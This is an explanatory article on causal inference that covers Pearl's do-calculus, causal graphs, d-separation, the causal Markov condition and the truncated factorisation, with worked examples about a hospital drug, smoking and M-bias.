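# When the effects of an action can be computed from observational data: the do-calculus and the Tian–Pearl results on causal Bayesian networks

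## Observing a variable and setting it

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for predicting what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, using data collected when nobody was setting it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, published the rules in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). They belong to causal inference, a field that statistics shares with epidemiology, economics and artificial intelligence. Causal inference uses records of what happened to predict the effects of actions, for example whether a drug would help the people who take it or whether a smoking ban would cut lung cancer. The usual way to answer such questions is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. But experiments are expensive and often illegal, as Tian and Shpitser (2009) point out in *On Identifying Causal Effects*, and often the only data available are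 records of what people did without any intervention.

Observational records are sometimes enough to compute the effect of an action, depending on which variables influence which and where the unmeasured influences lie. Researchers draw their assumptions about this as a diagram of arrows. They can then use a mechanical procedure to decide whether the effect can be computed from the recorded probabilities and, if it can, to find the formula. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, supplied the central step of that procedure, and two teams proved in 2006 that the finished version finds a formula whenever one exists. The diagram does not come from the data, so the answer is reliable only to the extent that the researchers' assumptions are correct.

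### Seeing and doing

Let X be a treatment and Y an outcome. The conditional probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the share of cases with Y=y among those in which X happened to equal x. It can be computed directly from the observational distribution P(V), the joint distribution of all measured variables V when nobody intervenes. The expression P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the probability that Y would equal y if someone set X to x for everybody, whatever value X would otherwise have taken. This is the interventional distribution, which a trial that randomises X estimates.

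Observing a variable and setting it can give very different probabilities for another variable. A fever makes it more likely that a person has flu, so P(flu | fever) is higher than P(flu). Raising someone's temperature in a sauna does not give them flu, so P(flu | do(fever)) is just P(flu). Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing a symptom would cure the disease, because the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution changes when someone changes the conditions that produced it. He concludes that every causal claim from observational data relies on a causal assumption that cannot be tested with the same data. A Bayesian statistician's initial guesses about a parameter tend to matter less as the sample grows, but a causal assumption such as "the treatment does not change the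 patient's gender" (Pearl's example) still matters however large the sample is.

Current work often places seeing and doing on a three-rung ladder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists the rungs as seeing, doing and imagining. It pairs seeing with supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and doing with multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying options and observing the reward from each. Imagining covers questions such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. The do-calculus concerns the step from seeing to doing.

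The operator do(X=x) stands for an idealised act that sets X and affects everything else only through X. Real measures rarely work this way. An order to treat every patient, for example, might also fill the wards and exhaust the nurses. Tian and Shpitser treat whether an actual measure is close enough to the ideal as an input to the theory, not part of it. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, makes whoever asks the question responsible for choosing the right query. If a policy has side effects, P(Y | do(X=x)) is the wrong query, and the quantity to compute is the effect of the policy with its side effects included.

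### A hospital's records

Suppose a hospital gives some of its patients a drug. Z=1 means that a patient's illness is severe and Z=0 that it is mild. X=1 means that the patient got the drug, and Y=1 that the patient recovered. Half the patients are severe cases, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. The doctors favour the severe cases when they hand out the drug: P(X=1 | Z=1) = 0.8, but P(X=1 | Z=0) = 0.2. Recovery depends on both severity and treatment. For a thousand patients, the average counts are these:

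| | Treated (X=1) | Untreated (X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (Z=1) | 200 of 400 recover (0.5) | 30 of 100 recover (0.3) |
| Mild (Z=0) | 90 of 100 recover (0.9) | 320 of 400 recover (0.8) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (0.58) | 350 of 500 recover (0.70) |

So P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.58 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.70. Treated patients do better than untreated ones in both of the upper rows but recover less often overall, so someone who read only the bottom row would advise against the drug. The overall recovery rate is lower for treated patients because 400 of the 500 are severe cases, compared with 100 of the 500 untreated patients.

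If Z recorded severity before treatment, a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would have the same mix of severe and mild cases in both groups, and the drug would do better, by 0.70 to 0.55. But suppose that Z recorded severity a week after treatment began, and that the drug itself had made people worse. Every number in the table could be the same. The drug would then be leaving 80 per cent of those who take it severely ill, against 20 per cent of the rest, and a trial would find 0.58 against 0.70, as in the bottom row. The same records therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether severity influences treatment or treatment influences severity.

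### Causal graphs

A causal graph records that missing knowledge. It has a node for each variable and arrows for possible direct causal influences. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The hospital's graph has three arrows: Z → X, because severity influences the doctors' choice of treatment; Z → Y, because severe cases recover less often; and X → Y, for any effect of the drug on recovery. In the rival story, the first arrow is reversed to X → Z.

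A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it, and it is their child. Its ancestors are all the variables that lead to it along forward arrows, and its descendants are all those it leads to in the same way. In the hospital graph, X has one parent, Z, and one child, Y. A path is any unbroken run of edges, whichever way the arrows point. The two paths between X and Y are X → Y and X ← Z → Y. The second carries no effect of the drug, but it makes treatment and recovery go together in the records, which statisticians call confounding.

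Most of the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow allows for a direct influence, which the data may show to be weak or absent, while a missing arrow rules one out. A cautious modeller therefore draws more arrows, but then fewer effects can be computed from observational data.

### Structural equations and causal Bayesian networks

Pearl's preferred way to give such a graph a precise meaning is a set of structural equations, one for each variable. For the hospital:

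Z = f(U1)

X = g(Z, U2)

Y = h(X, Z, U3)

Each function describes the mechanism that determines one variable from its parents and a disturbance U, which represents everything the modeller has left out. In a graph like the hospital's, with no hidden influences shared between variables, the disturbances are independent of one another. Pearl reads the equality sign as "is determined by", which runs in one direction only. If y is the level of a symptom and x the severity of the disease, ordinary algebra turns y = βx + u into x = (y − u)/β, which could be read as the symptom producing the disease. The arrow from disease to symptom rules out that reading.

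With numbers filled in, the hospital's equations can be run as a simulation. For each patient, we draw U1, U2 and U3 as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Z is 1 if U1 is below 0.5. X is 1 if U2 is below 0.8 for a severe patient, or below 0.2 for a mild one. Y is 1 if U3 is below the recovery rate in the table for that patient's X and Z. Over many draws, the simulation reproduces the frequencies in the hospital's records. To simulate do(X=1), we replace the second equation with X = 1, leave the other two unchanged and draw again. The interventional distribution P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is defined as the probability of Y=y in the altered model. On the graph, replacing the equation for X removes every arrow into X.

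The simulation also shows why observing X=1 differs from setting it. Conditioning on X=1 keeps only the patients for whom the second equation yielded 1, mostly severe cases, while replacing the equation with X=1 keeps all the patients.

Computing the effect of an intervention from observational data requires an assumption called modularity, which says that intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms of all the others unchanged. For example, a drug must work the same way on a patient assigned to take it as on a similar patient whose doctor chose it.

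For many purposes, the functions and disturbances are unnecessary. A causal Bayesian network keeps the graph and gives each variable a probability distribution conditional on its parents, with the same assumption that each distribution doesn't change when someone intervenes on another variable. The hospital's network consists of the graph and seven probabilities, one for Z, two for X and four for Y. The network and the equations give the same answers about interventions, but the equations also determine what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

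The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network only summarise which variables are independent of which. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) fairly objects that Pearl's causal graphs look identical to these networks, so their extra causal content isn't visible. It favours adding a node for each variable to show whether someone is setting that variable or leaving it alone. In the hospital example, the graphs with Z → X and X → Z fit the records equally well as ordinary Bayesian networks, but they predict opposite results for the trial when read as causal networks.

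### Hidden common causes

The hospital example is easy because the records include severity, but often a variable that influences both treatment and outcome is unrecorded. The standard illustration, which Tian and Shpitser take from Pearl, concerns smoking, tar in the lungs and lung cancer. Smoking deposits tar, and tar may cause cancer. But there might also be a hidden common cause, an unknown genotype that inclines people to smoke and separately raises their risk of cancer. Researchers usually represent a hidden common cause with a bidirected edge, a dashed line with an arrowhead at each end, between the two variables it influences (smoking ↔ cancer), instead of giving it its own node. The edge means that something unmeasured may be acting on both variables, not that they cause each other.

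The missing edges in the smoking graph are also assumptions. There is no arrow straight from smoking to cancer, so any effect of smoking on cancer must pass through tar. There is no bidirected edge at tar, so the genotype can affect tar only through smoking. A sceptic could doubt either assumption.

A graph of the measured variables is called semi-Markovian if it has bidirected edges as well as arrows, and Markovian if it has no bidirected edges. If the hospital lost its severity column, its Markovian graph would become a semi-Markovian one with only the edges X → Y and X ↔ Y. Only the bottom row of the table would remain, and nobody could compute the trial's result from that row and the new graph.

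Hidden common causes do not always prevent an effect from being computed, and it matters a great deal which variables they affect. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with a problem from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and so raise their oat yield. They insist on choosing which plots to treat, and they base the choice on last year's eelworm population. That population also affects this year's and is related to the number of birds and other predators that will eat the worms. Nobody measured last year's population or the predators, but the investigators have soil samples from before the fumigation, after it and at the end of the season. Pearl's diagram shows that the total effect of fumigation on yield can be computed from these samples, the yields and the record of which plots the farmers treated. The effect would no longer be computable if a hidden common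 cause also linked the yield to the end-of-season worm population, but the original formula would still hold if the added cause instead linked the yield to the population just after treatment.

### How the theory came about

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first such diagrams. In 1918 he invented path analysis, which combines correlations with prior causal knowledge, and he soon used it to estimate how far heredity and environment account for the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, attributes its cool reception partly to Karl Pearson's hostility to the idea of causation and partly to its unfamiliar formalism. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out the effect of a government policy by changing one equation in a model and keeping the rest, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold changed this to deleting the equation. James Robins came to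 the subject as a physician who was often asked at workers' compensation hearings whether a chemical had probably killed someone, according to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*. In his 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, he accounted for the fact that sick workers leave their jobs and so stop being exposed, and he found harm from arsenic among copper smelter workers that standard methods had missed. The formula he used is a general version of the one that gives the hospital's trial result. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines introduced causal graphs in their modern form in 1993, and Pearl published his three rules two years later. In 2002 Tian and Pearl found the exact condition under which the effect of a single variable on all the others is computable. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification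 of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, proved that Pearl's rules can derive every computable effect. Huang and Valtorta (2012) proved this independently in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, a 2006 conference paper that went online in 2012.

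## The Markov condition and d-separation

Each of Pearl's three rules applies only when a causal graph makes certain variables independent of others, so we need a way to read independences off a graph. The starting point is the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which rain wets the pavement and John slips on the wet pavement, so the graph is rain → wet pavement → slipping. The only parent of slipping is the wet pavement, and rain is a non-descendant of slipping. If we already know that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained therefore doesn't change the probability that John slipped.

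### The factorisation

The Markov condition is equivalent to a formula for the joint distribution of all the variables:

P(v) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i)

Here pa_i stands for the values of the parents of V_i, and the product has one factor for each variable. In the hospital example the formula becomes P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). The share of patients who are severely ill, treated and recovered is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the table's 200 patients in a thousand.

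*The Markov Condition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derives the formula as follows. A causal graph has no cycles, so we can number the variables with causes before effects. The rules of probability let us write any joint distribution as P(v_1) P(v_2 | v_1) P(v_3 | v_1, v_2) and so on. In each factor, the variables after the bar include all the parents of the variable before it and none of its descendants. The Markov condition then lets us drop everything after the bar except the parents.

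To go the other way, we start from the product, pick a variable V_i, and sum over its descendants, starting with the last in the order. Each descendant's factor sums to 1, because the probabilities of a variable's values add up to 1 whatever values its parents take. This leaves the joint distribution of V_i and its non-descendants, in which V_i appears only in the factor P(v_i | pa_i). Dividing by the distribution of the non-descendants leaves P(v_i | pa_i), as the Markov condition requires.

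A graph restricts the distribution only through its missing arrows. With yes-or-no variables, a distribution that fits the rain graph takes five probabilities to specify (one for rain, two for the pavement and two for slipping), while an unrestricted distribution over three such variables takes seven. The hospital graph joins every pair of variables, so it takes all seven, and every distribution of Z, X and Y fits it. The hospital's records therefore could not show whether severity influences treatment or the reverse.

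### Chains, forks and colliders

The Markov condition directly covers only independence given a variable's parents. It implies many other independences, which can be hard to spot. D-separation (the d stands for "directional") tests for them by tracing the paths between two variables. Any three consecutive variables on a path form one of three patterns. The student examples in this table come from *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

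| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet pavement → slipping | open | blocked |
| Fork | caffeine ← heavy courseload → low grades | open | blocked |
| Collider | procrastination → exam grades ← test anxiety | blocked | open |

In a chain or a fork, the two outer variables are usually associated, and conditioning on the middle variable removes the association. For example, students who drink a lot of coffee may have lower grades because a heavy courseload causes both, and the association disappears among students with the same courseload. In a collider, the two causes are independent until we learn something about their common effect.

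An example with two fair coins shows why. Let A=1 if the first coin lands heads, B=1 if the second does, and C=1 if at least one of them does. The four outcomes are equally likely, and A and B are independent. Learning that C=1 rules out only the outcome with two tails. A=1 in two of the three remaining outcomes, so P(A=1 | C=1) = 2/3. If we then learn that B=1, two outcomes remain, and A=1 in one of them, so the probability falls to 1/2. If we instead learn that B=0, the first coin must be heads. Neither coin affects the other, but once we know that C=1, learning how one landed changes the probability that the other landed heads. Geiger and Pearl describe the same effect with a broken pipe as a second possible cause of the wet pavement. Once we know that the pavement is wet, learning that a pipe broke makes rain less likely, because the pipe already explains the water.

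Evidence about the collider has a similar effect, even when we do not see the collider itself. Suppose a friend reports whether C=1 and is right nine times in ten. Given a report that C=1, the probability that A=1 is 0.64, and it falls to 0.5 if we also learn that B=1. The report is a descendant of C, which is why the full definition mentions descendants:

A set of variables Z **blocks** a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z **d-separates** X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

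Researchers can unintentionally condition on a collider through the way they choose their sample. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, imagines that anxiety and weight are unrelated but that both raise blood pressure. In a study restricted to people with a given level of hypertension, the less anxious people will tend to be heavier. Hypertension will not appear as a variable in the data, since everyone in the sample has the same level of it.

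### Longer paths, and the M-shaped graph

Suppose that winter makes both rain and broken pipes more likely. The graph now has the arrows winter → rain, winter → broken pipe, rain → wet pavement, broken pipe → wet pavement and wet pavement → slipping. Rain and the broken pipe are independent given the season, because both paths between them are blocked. The path rain ← winter → broken pipe is a fork, and knowing the season blocks it. The path rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe is a collider, and it is blocked because we know nothing about the pavement or about anyone slipping. If we also learn that John slipped, the collider opens, because slipping is a descendant of wet pavement, and rain and the broken pipe are no longer independent.

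The same tracing exposes a trap in the analysis of treatments. Suppose researchers are studying a drug that in fact does nothing. Half the population is anxious about its health (A=1) and half is frail (B=1), independently of each other. Anxious people are more likely to take the drug (X=1), with probability 0.8 against 0.2 for the rest. Frail people are more likely to end up in hospital (Y=1), also with probability 0.8 against 0.2. Everyone who is anxious or frail saw a doctor in the year before the study (M=1), and nobody else did. The only path between the drug and hospital is

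X ← A → M ← B → Y

which looks like a letter M if A and B are drawn at the top. M is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as we leave M alone. The raw comparison is then correct: half of those who took the drug go to hospital, and so do half of those who did not.

A careful researcher might still want to compare similar people by separating those who had seen a doctor from those who had not. Among those who had, A and B are related in the same way as the two coins when at least one came up heads. In this group, 53 per cent of those who took the drug go to hospital, against 70 per cent of those who did not. Among people who had not seen a doctor, the figure is 20 per cent whether or not they took the drug. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population, three quarters and one quarter, gives 45 per cent with the drug and 57.5 per cent without it. The drug therefore appears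 to keep one person in eight out of hospital, although it has no effect.

M was recorded before anyone took the drug, so the familiar advice to adjust for everything measured before treatment fails here. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, proved more generally that if adjusting for a set of variables opens a non-causal path from treatment to outcome, the adjustment gives the wrong effect in some model with that graph. In this example, we can avoid the bias by leaving M out, or by conditioning on A or B along with M, which blocks the path at a fork.

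A researcher cannot always leave M out of the conditioning set. Pearl's 1995 paper contains a graph in which the variable in M's position also influences treatment and outcome directly. Not conditioning on it leaves the short path X ← M → Y open, while conditioning on it alone opens the long path. The researcher has to condition on it together with another variable from the long path.

If nobody measured anxiety or frailty, the graph of the measured variables is X ↔ M ↔ Y. Two arrowheads still meet at M, so M is a collider. Shpitser and colleagues note that replacing hidden variables with bidirected edges preserves every d-separation among the measured ones, so the d-separation test also works on semi-Markovian graphs.

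Tracing paths by hand becomes tedious in large graphs. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) describes a different test, devised by Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues. We delete every variable except those in X, Y and Z and their ancestors, join any two parents of the same child with a line, and erase all the arrowheads. Z separates X from Y if every remaining route between them passes through Z. In the drug example with M in the conditioning set, we join A to B, and the route X – A – B – Y avoids M. With nothing in the conditioning set, we delete M at the first step and no route is left. Geiger and colleagues also give a path-tracing algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

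### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems from the late 1980s connect d-separation to probability. Soundness states that if Z d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. Completeness states that if Z does not d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. Therefore, no other test based only on the graph could find more independences.

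In *Causal Networks*, a 1988 paper that went online much later, Verma and Pearl (2013) prove soundness by adding one variable at a time. Let N be the last variable in the causal order, so it has no children, and assume that the theorem holds for the graph without N. Suppose that Z d-separates N from Y. None of N's parents can be in Y, since an arrow would then join N to Y directly. Z also d-separates Y from any parent of N outside Z, because an open path from Y to that parent would continue along the arrow into N. By assumption, these parents are therefore independent of Y given Z. By the Markov condition, N is independent of Y given these parents and Z. It follows by contraction, a general property of conditional independence, that N and these parents are together independent of Y given Z, so N alone is too. Similar arguments cover the cases in which other variables accompany N or N is in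 the conditioning set.

Geiger and Pearl proved that d-separation is complete by constructing, for any two variables that are not d-separated, a distribution in which they are dependent. They also showed that, for any graph, a single distribution can have exactly the independences found by d-separation.

Computers have since checked parts of this theory. Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness*, verified an interventional form of soundness for all finite graphs, and the ordinary conditional form for the chain, the fork and the collider. Zhang and colleagues used another proof checker, Rocq, to show that d-separation has a meaning that does not depend on probability. They start from structural equations and change the value of one variable, u, by altering its disturbance or those of its ancestors. If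 this changes a variable in the conditioning set, they restore that variable by altering disturbances further up its chain of causes, and repeat as needed. A variable v is d-separated from u exactly when no such series of changes can alter v, whatever functions the equations use.

In the collider u → w ← v, keeping w fixed can make u and v dependent even though neither influences the other. Suppose w is 1 when exactly one of u and v is 1, and w is kept at 1. Changing u from 0 to 1 would turn w to 0, and one way to restore it is to change v from 1 to 0.

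### Causal graphs and faithfulness

So far, the Markov condition has been a mathematical relation between a distribution and a graph whose arrows need not represent causes. We can check it by calculation from the full distribution. The causal Markov condition is an assumption about the world: if the arrows show the actual direct causes and the graph omits no common cause of its variables, then the real distribution satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. The hospital distribution satisfies the Markov condition for both graphs, but at most one of them can be the true causal graph.

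Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. It can fail when influences cancel. Suppose the hospital's untreated mild cases had recovered at a rate of 0.65 instead of 0.8. The recovery rate for all untreated patients would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.58, the same as for treated patients. Treatment and recovery would then be independent in the records, although the arrow X → Y would still be correct and the drug would still improve recovery in both severe and mild cases. The doctors' preference for treating severe cases would hide the drug's benefit.

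With the other rates fixed, the overall figures match only when the untreated recovery rates for severe and mild cases, s and m, satisfy 0.2s + 0.8m = 0.58. This equation defines a line in the square of possible values, and a line has zero area. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (Meek 2013, originally published in 1995) proves the general result for discrete variables. Each independence not implied by the graph requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation, and the solutions of all these equations together have zero volume. If the probabilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, an unfaithful case would therefore have probability zero.

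The theorem is less reassuring in practice, because some systems are built to make influences cancel and because a near cancellation looks the same as an exact one in a finite sample. A thermostat that works well, for example, keeps the indoor temperature almost unrelated to the weather. And if the rate for mild cases were 0.66 instead of 0.65, data on a thousand patients would not reveal the difference. Meek concludes that the interesting problems for learning graphs from data concern near violations of faithfulness. Faithfulness matters to methods that try to discover the graph, but computing an effect from a given graph requires only the causal Markov condition, since the calculation uses the independences that the graph implies and does not assume that there are no others.

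### Is the causal Markov condition true?

The best-known argument for the Markov condition starts from structural equations with jointly independent disturbances. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) restates Pearl's proof. A variable's non-descendants, including its parents, depend only on the other variables' disturbances, so they are independent of its own disturbance. Once the parents' values are known, the variable varies only through its own disturbance. It is therefore independent of its non-descendants given its parents, as the Markov condition requires.

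The proof is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. If two disturbances share a hidden cause, the model omits a common cause and needs a bidirected edge to represent it. A harder objection concerns causes that act by chance.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, raised an objection to the Markov condition in the 1990s, in papers including *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999). She imagines a factory whose process yields a useful chemical in only 80 per cent of runs. Those runs, and only those, also yield a pollutant. The process is the only common cause of the two products, and neither causes the other. The Markov condition would therefore make them independent given that the process is running, so they would appear together in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of runs. In her example they appear together in 80 per cent.

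The standard reply is that the model lacks a variable. There must be a reaction between the start of the process and its products that either takes place or doesn't, and the products are independent given whether it does. Real factories are surely like this. Cartwright can answer that her factory has no such reaction, only a cause that sometimes produces both effects together.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the condition on different grounds, arguing that anyone who gives it up must also give up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. In outline, they argue that if we fix a variable's direct causes, its remaining variation comes from outside the graph and so behaves as if someone were setting the variable by hand. Setting a variable by hand changes only its effects, so the remaining variation can be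 associated only with those effects. The second step relies on modularity. In the factory, someone who poured extra chemical into its tank would not add any pollutant to the other tank, yet chance variation in the chemical is perfectly matched by variation in the pollutant. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward add that such spontaneous correlations conflict with widely shared expectations about causes.

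Cartwright rejects the argument in *From metaphysics to method* (2006). She objects that the proof is invalid and that it assumes any relation which passes a certain test is causal, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Hausman and Woodward had already acknowledged in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that her earlier comments exposed gaps, and had rebuilt their central argument. The crux is whether chance variation can be treated like an outside intervention on one variable at a time. Cartwright designed her factory example so that it cannot, because a single chance event determines both products. Hausman and Woodward therefore seem to need an assumption very close to the independent disturbances in Pearl's proof, and this does not follow from the claim that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Papineau makes that independence part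 of what causation is, describing causal structure as a system of laws whose outside influences are independent of one another.

The factory example poses little problem for computing effects, because a bidirected edge can represent the association between the chemical and the pollutant. The theory of hidden common causes then applies, whether or not a hidden variable exists. Papineau also discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which Venice's water levels and London's bread prices have both risen since 1800 and so are correlated without any causal link. This is more a problem with the data than with the Markov condition, because two centuries of rising readings are not repeated draws from one distribution, and Janzing and Schölkopf list such draws among the requirements of these methods.

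Entangled photons are a more serious exception. When two such photons meet polarisers set at the same angle, either both pass or both are absorbed, even though the state in which they were emitted does not determine which outcome occurs. Adding a bidirected edge does not help, because the physicist John Bell proved that no ordinary hidden common cause can reproduce the full pattern of results across different angles, unless something at one detector influences the other or the source is linked to the experimenters' choice of angles. A modeller who rejects both possibilities has to give up the causal Markov condition for these experiments.

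## The factorisation formula for fully observed networks

When the records cover every variable in a causal graph, a single formula gives the effect of any intervention. It follows from the Markov factorisation, P(v) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), and modularity. Suppose that someone sets a group of variables T to the values t. By modularity, every variable outside T keeps its factor, because its mechanism has not changed. A variable in T now takes its assigned value whatever values its parents have, so its factor becomes 1 for that value and 0 for every other value. The result is the truncated factorisation:

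P(v | do(t)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), with one factor for each variable outside T, if v agrees with t

P(v | do(t)) = 0 if v does not agree with t

Summing over the variables that are of no interest then gives the distribution of any outcome.

The formula has had several names. Robins's 1986 paper contains a version for sequential treatments, which he called the g-computation algorithm formula (now usually the g-formula). Richardson and Rotnitzky describe it as the joint distribution with the treatment terms removed. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called the general result the manipulation theorem in 1993, and Pearl called it truncated factorization in 2000.

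### The hospital's trial result

The hospital's records factorise as P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Setting X removes the middle factor, and summing over severity gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z)

With the numbers from the table,

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

So the drug raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. The raw figure of 0.58 for treated patients is the average of the same two recovery rates with weights 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each.

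In the alternative model, where the drug influences severity, the factor for treatment is P(x), and removing it leaves the raw figures of 0.58 with the drug and 0.70 without it.

Removing a factor from a product is the same as dividing by it, so the formula can also be written as P(v | do(x)) = P(v) / P(x | pa_x) whenever v agrees with x. Ordinary conditioning instead divides by P(x), which is the same for every patient. In the records, 0.2 of all patients are severe, treated and recovered, and 0.09 are mild, treated and recovered. Conditioning on X=1 divides both shares by 0.5 and gives 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58. The interventional formula divides the severe share by 0.8 and the mild share by 0.2, which gives 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Each treated severe patient then counts as 1.25 patients and each treated mild patient as 5, so the 500 treated patients represent all 1,000. Epidemiologists call this inverse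 probability weighting, and they call the sum over severity standardisation. Miguel Hernán and James Robins prove in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) that the two always agree, provided that the probabilities in the denominators are positive.

### Which variables have to be measured

Every factor in the truncated factorisation is the conditional probability of one variable given its parents. If the data include all the variables and the graph is known, we can compute every factor, so the effect of any set of variables on any other is identifiable.

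A single effect needs much less. In the division formula, the only factor that has to be known separately is P(x | pa_x), and all the others can stay multiplied together inside P(v). Tian and Pearl show that the formula therefore remains correct when hidden common causes connect other variables, as long as no bidirected edge touches X. Summing over everything except the outcome and the parents gives

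P(y | do(x)) = Σ_pa P(y | x, pa_x) P(pa_x)

Suppose that wealthy patients arrive less severely ill and also recover more easily, and that the hospital doesn't record wealth. The graph gains a bidirected edge between severity and recovery. The doctors still look only at severity when they hand out the drug, so the formula still gives 0.70 and 0.55. But we could no longer compute the effect of severity on recovery from the records, because we couldn't separate it from the effect of wealth. If the doctors also favoured wealthy patients when handing out the drug, treatment would have an unmeasured parent and the figures for the drug would be wrong. The parents of X are a safe set to adjust for, but other sets can also work, and the do-calculus can find them.

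Robins's case of successive treatments shows why the formula is more than a way of comparing like with like. Richardson and Rotnitzky take patients with HIV who may receive antiretroviral drugs at two times, A1 and A2. Just before the second, doctors measure the patient's CD4 count (L), a measure of the immune system's strength, and their decision depends on it. The outcome Y is survival. The records factorise as P(a1) P(l | a1) P(a2 | a1, l) P(y | a1, l, a2). Removing the two treatment factors leaves

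P(y | do(a1, a2)) = Σ_l P(l | a1) P(y | a1, l, a2)

Ignoring the CD4 count gives the wrong effect for the second treatment, because doctors consider the count when choosing that treatment. If an analyst instead compares only patients with the same count, the estimated effect of the first treatment is wrong, since part of its benefit may come from raising the count. Holding the count fixed also opens a path between the first treatment and the patient's unmeasured immune function, because the count is a collider that both influence. The formula avoids both errors by weighting each count by how often it occurs after the first treatment a1. Robins proved that in such cases the usual method of his time could find an effect even when treatment affected nobody.

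### Positivity

The division formula fails if P(x | pa_x) is zero for some group of patients who exist. Suppose the hospital had given the drug to every severe patient. The records would contain no untreated severe patients, so the recovery rate of severe patients without the drug, s, would be unknown. P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) would be 0.5s + 0.4, which could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, while P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would still be 0.70. Positivity prevents this by requiring that every group defined by the adjustment variables has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared.

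A computer program may not report the failure. If it applies the weights to the untreated patients, who are all mild cases, it gives each a weight of 1.25 and returns 0.40. Compared with 0.70, that looks like a benefit of 30 percentage points, twice the real one. *Causal Inference* shows that, in general, the weighted average counts only the groups in which the treatment sometimes occurs, so the comparison is between two different populations.

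Hernán and Robins note that positivity applies only to the variables the analysis adjusts for, so if eye colour isn't one of them, it doesn't matter that no blue-eyed patient got the drug. They also note that data can sometimes confirm positivity, but no data on the treated and untreated can confirm that the analysis includes every variable it needs. Including more variables makes it more plausible that none is missing, but makes positivity harder to satisfy. Twenty yes-or-no parents define over a million groups, and a real hospital would have no patients in most of them.

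### Three conditions on a set of experiments

The calculations so far start from a graph and predict the results of experiments. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks*, start from the experimental results and ask whether a single causal Bayesian network, of unknown structure, could have produced them all. They assume that the distribution of all the variables is known under every possible intervention, with every group of variables set to every combination of values. Two yes-or-no variables X and Y give nine distributions: one with no intervention, two with X set, two with Y set and four with both set. Each further yes-or-no variable triples the number, so ten variables give 59,049.

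A causal Bayesian network could have produced the collection exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

- Effectiveness: for every set of variables T, P(t | do(t)) = 1.
- Markov: for any two disjoint sets A and B, with R standing for all the remaining variables, P(a, b | do(r)) = P(a | do(b, r)) × P(b | do(a, r)).
- Recursiveness: if X0 affects X1, X1 affects X2, and so on up to Xk, then Xk does not affect X0. Here "X affects Y" means that P(y | do(x, w)) differs from P(y | do(w)) for some values x, y and w, where W is a set of other variables and may be empty.

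Real experiments can violate effectiveness. If a tenth of the patients assigned to a drug throw it away, P(X=1) in that arm of the trial is 0.9 rather than 1, so assigning the drug has not set X to 1.

Recursiveness fails when there is feedback. Suppose two petrol stations watch each other's prices. Setting the price at either station changes the price at the other, so no acyclic graph can represent them. With more variables, recursiveness must also rule out longer loops, because X might affect Y, Y affect Z and Z affect X without any two of them affecting each other.

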